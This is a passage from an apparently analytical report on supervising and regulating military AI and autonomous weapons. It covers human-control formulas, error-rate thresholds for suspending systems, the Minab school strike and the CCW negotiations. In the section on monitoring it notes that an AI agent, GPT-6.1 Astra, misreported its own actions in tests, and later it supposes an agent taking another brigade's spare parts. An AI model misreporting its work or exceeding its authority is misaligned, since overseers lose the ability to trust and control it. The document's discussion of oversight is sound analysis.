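Two services and a few accidents are too little evidence to establish which approach is safer. The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from theirs, so training people to be sceptical may only replace one kind of error with another. Exercises should therefore include both situations, and instructors should record how often a crew accepts false information and how often it rejects true information. CSET also recommends standards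 for what users must understand about a system, with requalification where appropriate. Requalification would be particularly useful after a software update, because a crew's experience of the old version may no longer apply.

### Three formulas for human control

Governments and campaigners disagree about what to call the supervision they want. The most widely used phrase is "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 popularised. The phrase implies that a person without the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome is not really in control. Boardman and McNeish note that several states consider it too ambiguous for law.

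The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", omits "control". The CCW drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both words but lets the circumstances determine how much of each. Britain uses a similar phrase, "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and applies it to a system's whole life from design onwards.

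Suppose a commander sends a munition without a radio link to search five kilometres of farmland for rocket launchers. Under the American formula, a well-informed decision to launch could be enough. Meaningful human control would probably require either a way to recall the munition or limits tight enough to make recall unnecessary. Under the CCW formula, the launch decision might be enough in an empty desert but not near a village. The limits on targets, area and time in the CCW drafts make the formula somewhat more specific. Under a provisional text from May 2025, states were also to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", according to Kahn and colleagues.

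An officer with 86 seconds to approve each target on a list would hardly have meaningful control, but neither the American directive nor the CCW text would normally cover a stand-alone program that draws up such a list. Negotiators also removed a rule requiring a person to review military targets selected by AI before an attack, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo.

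None of the formulas contains a number, so a determined programme office could claim to satisfy any of them. A drafter would probably achieve more by adding measurable requirements than by winning the argument over which adjective to use. These requirements could include a minimum review time, a maximum number of systems per supervisor and a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch in trials.

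### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

A new chapter in the revised US joint targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, the doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and the advances of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

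The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for complying with the law of war, whatever tools they use.

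A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future security conditions.

The reply does not contradict the report, because the official described what the Pentagon does now and the disputed chapter is about what it may do later. If the armed forces make the change, an attack that now needs a supervisor's approval could go ahead while the supervisor is distracted, overloaded or cut off. "Critical" also needs a definition, because an official could argue that approving the hundredth similar target of the day is routine.

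### Whether supervision is becoming nominal

Küsters and Conradie argue that much of today's supervision is nominal. In the United States and Israel, people formally approve or veto every target that AI recommends, but the number of targets, the speed of the process, the pressure to produce results and the opacity of the software make real control unlikely. Küsters and Conradie blame the way armed forces have organised the work more than the technology.

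This argument is convincing about what can go wrong but less so about what has happened, because much of the evidence comes from investigative reporting that outsiders cannot easily check. Early reports about Lavender suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

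If commanders accept a list on which one person in ten is not a legitimate target, an officer who follows the rules diligently will still approve many wrong attacks. Giving her more time to review targets would do little good unless the commanders also required stronger evidence.

Boardman and McNeish are more optimistic about fast systems. Live supervision may be impossible because an enemy jams the link, the system has to react too quickly, or there are too many systems to watch. People can still exercise control beforehand by restricting where, when and how a system acts and by deciding when it must abort. But they have to anticipate what might go wrong, and sudden failures often come from conditions that nobody anticipated. Prepared responses don't help in such cases, though limits on area, time and numbers do.

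Civil aviation has used both approaches. Airbus aircraft have limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing pilots can override theirs, and CSET notes that both makers have good safety records. But when ice disrupted the speed readings of an Air France Airbus in 2009, the autopilot switched off, and the crew, facing many alerts, stalled the aircraft and crashed. A weapon that reaches one of its limits should therefore break off the attack itself instead of handing control to a person who has been doing something else.

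How far preset limits can replace a human supervisor depends on how much time there is to act. An incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation, so control has to come mostly from limits set in advance. A mobile rocket launcher may drive away within minutes. A building will still be there after a 20-minute check, although the people inside may have changed. Armies have a strong case for letting supervisors monitor missile defences instead of approving each interception, but they should not be able to use the same argument to hurry officers through a list of buildings.

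An army can also test how well its human reviewers catch a system's errors. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could plant false targets in the same way, with a separate safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking them. If reviewers caught all 60 of 60 false targets, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that they miss no more than about 1 in 20 errors of that kind. If they missed most of them, the army should treat the system as autonomous and limit it accordingly, even if its manual describes it as supervised.

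## Monitoring fielded systems and withdrawing them after incidents

A reviewer who rejects a wrong target prevents one bad attack, but another unit with the same software may encounter the same error. Somebody therefore has to collect error reports from every unit, notice when there are too many, and take the system out of use until engineers have dealt with the cause.

### The monitoring cycle

Suppose officials have approved the loitering munition for farmland, on condition that no more than 1 percent of its engagements hit the wrong object. Once it is in service, monitoring has seven steps:

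1. Record what each munition sensed and did. A munition that destroys itself has to transmit its last images, its classification and its software version before impact. If jamming blocks the transmission, analysts should count the result as unknown, not as a success.
2. Compare the records with the test results, including the conditions as well as the errors.
3. Suspend the munition when errors reach a threshold that officials fixed before fielding.
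4. Investigate the cause, and find out which other systems share it.
5. Correct it, by retraining the model, narrowing the area of use or changing the crews' instructions.
6. Retest, with the old trials and new ones that reproduce the incident.
7. Approve the munition again, through officials who are free to refuse.

Comparing images from the front with those used in testing can give a warning before a munition hits a wrong target. If a tenth of the test images showed snow but half of the images from the front do, the munition is working largely outside the conditions its testers emphasised.

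The records also must not depend on people's memories. US Navy investigators could correct the Vincennes crew's account of a descending aircraft because the ship's Aegis system had recorded its own data. For AI agents, the network should keep the log, since an agent may describe its own actions inaccurately, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

### Acting on the first accident

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes "iterative assessment", which has two parts. In iterative review, lawyers treat their approval of a system as provisional and revise it as evidence arrives from the field. In iterative assessment during deployment, commanders look for harm after each attack and change how they use the system.

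In Kwik's main example, which is hypothetical, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on local clothing, seen from a certain angle, makes the model misclassify the wearer. The testers had tested the model on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons report such deaths, but each platoon commander knows only of his own case and takes it for an isolated accident.

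A rule that requires a new review after a modification would not help here, because neither the drones nor their surroundings have changed. People have only learned something about the drones that was already true. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation" and thinks it should reopen a review, as a software update might.

Platoons therefore have to share reports with one another and with their superiors. Commanders who saw all the reports could tell that the errors were related to local civilians, even without knowing about the clothing. Kwik would accept a commander's decision to stop using the drones, to launch them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby, or to keep them for defence in places without local civilians. A commander who avoided only people in distinctive clothes would be acting unreasonably, because he would be guessing at a cause nobody had confirmed.

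In another example, a language model that advises on targets detects haste in officers' prompts and prioritises speed over accuracy. Engineers could tell the officers to avoid words such as "faster", but the model might also react to anger or desperation. Kwik thinks it would be prudent to retire the model and recommend extensive testing.

International humanitarian law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them, so the first accident may be lawful. But attackers must also take feasible precautions against foreseeable harm to civilians. The legal argument is that once reports show a pattern of accidents, the next death is foreseeable, and sending the same drones into the same conditions becomes unreasonable. The argument also covers a commander whose own drones have never failed, if those drones use the same algorithm. The US Law of War Manual gives it some support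 by listing after-action assessments among feasible precautions.

Kwik presents the framework as best practice rather than binding law, and concedes that Article 36 is hard to extend beyond a weapon's adoption. If a duty to act arises only when commanders learn of a pattern, commanders who collect no reports may never have that duty. Kwik recognises that, without monitoring, nobody can fairly call a failure to act unreasonable. A regulator would therefore need to impose a separate duty to collect and share reports.

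### A threshold for suspension

With pooled reports, an army can calculate when errors have become too frequent to put down to bad luck. At the accepted error rate of 1 percent, 500 engagements should produce about 5 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of *k* or more is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(500, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(500 − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 500.

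For *k* = 12 this is about 0.005. A munition that meets its standard would reach 12 errors about once in 200 such periods, so 12 errors are a good reason to suspend it. The army can do so as soon as the twelfth error occurs, even if that is after only 90 engagements, without raising the risk of a false alarm.

The threshold is less reliable for detecting a moderate decline. If the true error rate has doubled to 2 percent, 500 engagements have only a 30 percent chance of producing at least 12 errors. The army also needs a faster trigger for sudden failures, such as at least 5 errors in a block of 50 engagements. If the error rate were still 1 percent, that would happen in only about one block in 7,000. If the munition suddenly began getting half its targets wrong, the army would usually see 5 errors within about ten engagements.

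Monitoring and withdrawal both depend on people counting errors, and on a battlefield they miss many. Drawing on work by Hathaway and Khan, Kwik reports that US after-action assessments are under-resourced, often slow and incomplete, and focus mostly on whether the attack achieved its military aim. A munition that destroys a farmer's truck by mistake may look like a success from the air, and in areas the army does not control, there may be nobody to check on the ground.

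The table shows the chance of suspension within 500 engagements if staff find only 40 percent of the errors, first with the original threshold and then with a lower one that allows for the missing reports.

| True error rate | All errors found, threshold 12 | 40% found, threshold 12 | 40% found, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 3% | 82% | 2% | 39% |
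| 4% | 98% | 11% | 69% |

With the original threshold, a munition three times as bad as its standard would almost certainly stay in use. Lowering the threshold to 7 helps, but it cannot recover the information lost when errors go unreported, and setting it correctly requires knowing what share of errors that is. An army could estimate this share by thoroughly investigating a random sample of its attacks, including those that looked successful. If the sample showed an error rate of 3 percent where routine reports had shown 1.2 percent, staff would know that routine reporting covered about two errors in five.

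Suspension can also do harm. If troops replace the munition with unguided artillery, they may kill more civilians than the faulty munition would have. An officer should therefore be able to override the threshold, but only through a written, time-limited order that compares the alternatives. A partial suspension, such as a ban on use in snow, will often be enough. The threshold is still useful because it makes withdrawal the default, so nobody has to argue for it in the middle of a battle.

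### Duties to report and to keep records

Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents with autonomous weapons that may have violated international humanitarian law, and for taking appropriate action. This requirement is stronger than the draft's paragraphs on testing, which use "should". But it does not set a deadline or require anyone to suspend the weapon, and because the mechanisms are internal, states do not have to tell other states about an incident.

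The duty is also limited to possible violations. It would not normally cover a Patriot that accidentally shoots down an allied aircraft, or a munition that mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher but runs out of battery before it attacks. Investigators would want that munition's records just as much as if it had hit the ambulance, because the flaw is the same.

The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software is more specific about records. It also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical and security-critical functions, and development teams remain fully accountable for the code. Reviewers must look for subtle bugs as well as security holes, and MeriTalk reports that they must also check automated tests written by AI. This is sensible, because if a model gets a requirement wrong, it may write both faulty code and a test that the code passes.

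Teams also have to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This record becomes part of an evidence package, similar to the component lists that software suppliers already provide. If a coding model turned out to handle dates badly, engineers could look up every program it had helped to write and might find the fault before it affected another squadron crossing the International Date Line.

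The instruction also requires the department's components to continuously monitor the performance of AI-enabled capabilities in operation, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Neither press account mentions a performance level at which use must stop. Recording which model helped write a program also does not replace recording what the program did on a particular day.

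### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

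| What an investigation has to establish | What officials have described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Why the file listed a military site | The site had been part of a military compound, and nobody corrected the entry after walls separated the school from the base, apparently by 2017 | Why years of satellite images did not prompt a correction |
| What the software did | The site went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets and emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Whether a trained model or a person moved it up the list |
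| What staff thought the software did | Some expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Why they expected this |
| Who checked the target | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed it | Whether such a review would have revealed the school |
| Where else the fault exists | A function that Palantir added to Maven later has caught some anomalies | How many other entries were wrong |

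One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site's classification was therefore out of date years before the strike. The error was not due to a model mistaking a school for a barracks in an image.

The officials do say that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also blame the demand for an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to finalise targets, and cuts that reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

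Palantir, which makes Maven, replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because the software may have done what the contract required while its users relied on it for a check it did not make. Investigators who looked only for a software malfunction would miss this.

Küsters and Conradie thought it increasingly certain that Anthropic's Claude selected the school, but this is still not known. The present evidence suggests that Minab was a failure of data and supervision, rather than a sudden collapse in a model's performance or an AI system acting against its operators' intent. But this evidence comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons for blaming software, data or budget cuts. To check it independently, someone would need Maven's logs, showing how old each piece of data was, what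 each reviewer saw and for how long.

Minab also shows a weakness in error-rate thresholds. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so one wrong target is an error rate of less than 0.1 percent, below the 1 percent accepted in the example. A rule therefore needs a second trigger based on harm, so that a single strike on a school or hospital starts an investigation and an immediate check of similar targets.

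Palantir's new function re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. This is a useful correction, but it could encourage the same over-reliance unless users know exactly what it checks. A regulator would also want somebody other than Palantir to test it, for example by planting outdated entries and counting how many it flags.

The results of the investigation have been slow to appear. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it in March, he said a general from outside Central Command would lead it and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

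By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then told some staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. News outlets had reported no release by early December.

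A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon would decide when the report was complete, so a deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

In September, the Los Angeles Times reports, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that American forces could have done more to check whether the school was a military target, and that their failure to do so "went beyond negligence". That finding is about responsibility, and it does little to help other users of Maven identify which of their own targets have the same fault.

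### What aviation shares and armies keep secret

Civil aviation separates learning from blame as far as it can. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents.

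Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a given type. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, they issued instructions to pilots but left the type in service. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the same flight-control software was involved. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, for 20 months in the United States, while Boeing changed the software and the regulator tested it. They had missed their best chance to prevent the second crash, even with a system built for sharing information.

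Armies could adopt confidential reporting fairly easily. A soldier who almost approved a false target has useful information, but will probably keep quiet if the report goes to the commander who writes his assessment. An office outside the chain of command could collect such reports, remove names and warn other units. The scheme would have to exclude deliberate violations of IHL, so that nobody could use confidentiality to escape prosecution.

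Publishing the lessons is harder because an enemy could exploit them. Airlines don't try to make each other's aircraft crash, but an enemy who learned that a munition fails in snow would attack when it snowed. If the threshold for withdrawing a weapon were published, an enemy might also use decoys to cause a few errors so that the army withdrew a good weapon. These are sound reasons to keep detailed failure conditions secret from the public, but not from other units with the same weapon. They are also poor reasons to keep this information from allies who have bought the weapon.

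Secrecy can also keep an army from learning from an incident. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long, but more than 50 pages are completely blank in the version given to the families. The parts the families can read offer little on how to prevent another such attack, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report. The attack was not an AI failure, and the blank pages may contain useful recommendations, but soldiers at other bases cannot use recommendations that are withheld from them.

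The case for secrecy looks particularly weak for the main error at Minab, because Iran already knows which of its buildings are schools. Details of American intelligence sources could stay classified. An army could also send out urgent lessons long before the full inquiry ends, as aviation regulators do with emergency directives to airlines. Within days of the strike, every targeting team could have received a short notice to recheck any site whose classification was older than its latest satellite image. The notice would have revealed almost nothing to an enemy, and it would not have required anyone to settle who was to blame first.

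## What states have agreed with one another

A notice about outdated target files would warn American units, but other armies may have the same fault. No army acting alone can control how its systems and an enemy's will react to each other, so states have to deal with these dangers together. By late 2026 they had a consensus text with no legal force, several voluntary declarations and a few promises about nuclear weapons, but no treaty on autonomous weapons.

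### From the first meetings to a single draft

The parties to the CCW took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch. A formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017 and produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. Its next substantial report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, which they were already obliged to do.

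Later in 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The consensus requirement gave every party a veto. After the August 2024 session, Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, complained that a minority was getting its way and that the group could not be further from a meaningful result.

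She was too pessimistic about whether the group would agree on anything. At that session its chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of talks. According to a United Nations transcript, he later said the text had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical details. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years.

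The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text also grew, from 42 in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) to more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A month later there were 76, including 70 parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are 55 percent of the convention's 128 parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

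### The December draft and the September report

The group formally adopted its report on 4 September 2026, though it finished in the early hours of the next day. It had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom for meeting a deadline that has passed.

Human Rights Watch called the result significantly watered down. It said the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL). It blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The table compares the December 2025 draft with what delegates and observers said about the September text.

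| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that "can" identify, select and engage targets | Those "capable of" doing so, whatever their purpose |
| Making, buying or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted by the chair on 3 September |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
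| Law this must serve | International law, in particular IHL | Law applicable in armed conflict (chair); IHL only (Human Rights Watch) |
| Limits on use | Targets, time, area, number of engagements, military objects | Number and military objects missing from the chair's September proposals |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must", but Turkey reads this as each state's existing duty |
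| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand it | States should ensure that it can be understood |
| The four properties | Absent | In the drafts until at least 3 September; absent at adoption (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed (Human Rights Watch) |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Reference removed (Human Rights Watch) |
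| Incidents | "Effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report | Shortened by the chair on 3 September |

The December draft did not contain the four properties. During the September session, Stop Killer Robots thanked the chair for having "reinstated" them, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September, Peru still praised the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing (United Nations). The deletion that Human Rights Watch describes must therefore have come in the last day and a half of the session. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he mentioned only a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", which fits that account.

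Russia objected that it didn't know what "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to help define them. Pakistan replied that each term served its own purpose. Commanders must judge a weapon's effects in advance, so they need it to be predictable, and to behave that way consistently, which is reliability. Investigators need traceability and explainability to establish responsibility afterwards. Russia's request for definitions was reasonable, since officials do use the words loosely, but Pakistan gave a good reason to define the terms rather than delete them.

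Human Rights Watch's point about the scope of the law is less certain. In the September session it had welcomed the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" because this included human rights law (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Many governments use this as another name for IHL, but human rights lawyers can argue that it covers more, because human rights law doesn't automatically stop applying when a war starts. The change therefore seems to have made the text vaguer, and probably narrower, without clearly limiting it to IHL.

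The reference to design and development was in a paragraph that asked states to take all the rules into account from the beginning. Russia wanted to delete it as a repetition of the paragraph on legal reviews. The two overlap, but a legal review can reject a munition that has no separate device for counting its shots, while a duty at the design stage would lead engineers to include one.

The paragraph numbers also suggest a late deletion. On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch described elements up to paragraph 47, but the next day Turkey cited paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations, which come after the elements (United Nations). At least two paragraphs had therefore been deleted or merged with others, including one that came before the paragraph on operational limits. In that part of the text, the United States had objected to the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate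 and limit. This ban matters more than any other for preventing sudden failures, so a drafter who wants to rely on the report should check whether it still contains the ban as a separate rule. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch's list omits an important deletion from the December draft, a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with IHL. In den Bosch explained that he removed it and left the matter to later negotiations because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations). Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regretted the removal. The remaining text covers the use of such weapons in much more detail than their sale.

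The rule on incidents also became weaker. Russia called it interference in a state's internal affairs. Pakistan pointed out that the rule prescribed no forum or procedure, and that customary law already includes a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious IHL violations. In den Bosch then cut the paragraph to what he considered its essence. He had already made clear that it concerned a state's own use of autonomous weapons, so it gave nobody a right to investigate another state's accidents.

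Not every change weakened the text. The December draft said that IHL applied "regardless of the technology used". The United States objected that some rules depend on technology, since the CCW has special rules for mines and incendiary weapons. The objection was correct, and in den Bosch removed the phrase. The new word order in "control and human judgment" is harder to assess. "Human" now modifies only "judgment", so a programme office might claim that an onboard safety program provides the control. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that people exercise the control (United Nations).

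On 3 September 2026, before the last deletions, Norway called the chair's draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to support a weaker text. Switzerland considered the same draft the minimum basis for going further. Neither blocked the final report. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that even the sentences with "must" only reflected each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the report created no new legal duties. It is still useful because 128 states now have a common description of the weapons and a list of measures that a procurement office can copy without waiting for a treaty.

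### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that the parties endorse the group's elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the next morning.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol (Anews).

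Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The change matters because delegations that negotiate a treaty have accepted that there should be one, and they argue about its contents. Under the new mandate, a state can spend two years improving the text and then recommend that it remain a voluntary guideline.

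Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged that it fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a treaty by the end of 2026. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes the same forum will one day supervise rules on software.

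News reports differ on which countries opposed a binding treaty. The Swiss broadcaster RTS said that the United States and Russia did. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), The Guardian described Russia as obstructing the talks by drawing them out, and the United States only as not supporting binding rules. The Associated Press cited campaigners who said that major powers, including both countries, were resisting.

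At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Turkey had said a few days earlier that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, so opposition extended beyond the two largest nuclear powers. Before November, the United States had already favoured national guidelines over binding international rules and objected to several paragraphs of the September text, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report. China was more guarded, supporting the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asking for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

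These statements show that Russia, Turkey and the United States all opposed a binding treaty, or at least a mandate to negotiate one. They do not show which delegation objected to "negotiate" on the last night. Thöni did not name any, and The Guardian's account of Russian delaying tactics does not rule out that several other delegations were content to let Russia speak for them.

### The General Assembly votes

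The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved one on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the CCW elements with a view to future negotiations |
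| 2026 | 163 | – | – | Negotiate an instrument |

The 2026 figure comes from the ICRC, which cited the call by 163 states, or 84 percent of the UN's 193 members, when it expressed regret at the outcome in Geneva. The number of supporters has barely changed in four years, but they have gradually voted for stronger resolutions. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the 2025 resolution a modest approach that failed to reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently. The 2026 version came closer to reflecting that wish.

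The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 resolution, which Israel also voted against. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so they do not bind any state.

Counts of the treaty's supporters differ widely. The 163 states voted for a resolution, the Guardian counted more than 100 that wanted a new treaty, and the 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of one particular text. A state can easily belong to the first group and not the last, because voting for a resolution requires very little of a government and does not commit it to any wording.

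### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States give different reasons for opposing a treaty. Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The claim about reducing harm has some support even among states on the other side, since the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. For example, a munition that reliably distinguishes a rocket launcher from a bus is less dangerous to the bus passengers than an artillery barrage.

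In 2025 the United States raised a more technical objection. It said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that IHL did not require and that states interpreted differently, and that combining judgment and control in one standard would leave even more room for different readings. It wanted the group to spell out what IHL already requires and add specific measures to help states comply (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

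This is a fair criticism of the phrase, since governments could agree to it with very different standards in mind. But it is a weaker reason to oppose a treaty, because a treaty could include the specific measures the United States asks for, just as the mine protocol specifies failure rates.

Austria wants a treaty partly because it fears a "myriad of national approaches". If each state decides for itself how much control IHL requires, an army can lower its standard during a war and still claim to obey the law. Austria also warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the disputes left over from September. The ICRC and Brazil also support a binding instrument. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires and is concerned about who would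 be accountable.

Much of the disagreement over whether IHL is sufficient comes from what each side expects the law to do. People who think of law as a basis for punishment may find it sufficient, because a court can use it to judge a completed attack reasonably well, asking whether the commander took feasible precautions and what he knew. People who want to prevent accidents will find it insufficient, because it is much less helpful to an engineer who has to decide whether 300 failure-free trials are enough, or to a buyer who wants to know whether two suppliers' munitions share a recognition model.

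Even an ambitious treaty might not cover some of these accidents. The CCW drafts concern compliance with IHL, and shooting down an ally by mistake does not generally violate it. Neither the December draft nor the September report is known to contain any rule on how many weapons may depend on one model. A state could therefore support a strong treaty in good faith and still field ten thousand munitions that share a model and all fail at once in snowy weather.

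Supporters of a treaty also have to decide whether to leave the CCW. The majority could start negotiations in the General Assembly or among themselves, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and it would almost certainly stay away.

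The mine ban provides evidence for both sides. More than 160 states joined and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to give up than mines, because armies expect to need them against other autonomous weapons. On the other hand, the new mandate may end in 2028 with another voluntary text, and by then armies will have bought many more autonomous weapons. States might sensibly use the two years in the CCW to settle definitions and technical measures, while preparing to move them to another forum if the mandate fails.

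### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration is broader than the CCW text because it covers all military uses of AI, including decision-support systems and agents. Some of its measures address sudden failures and unwanted behaviour quite directly. States that endorse it should define each system's uses, test it within them throughout its life, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences. They should also build in safeguards that detect unintended behaviour and let people disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

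These measures would cover an AI agent that takes another brigade's spare parts, although no CCW draft would. But the declaration has no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and each government judges its own performance. It is also unclear how closely the United States, which wrote the declaration, still follows it, since the administration that launched it left office in January 2025. Endorsement is therefore weak evidence that an army tests its systems well, but it does give allies and parliaments a useful list of questions to ask.

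The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. The document affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training.

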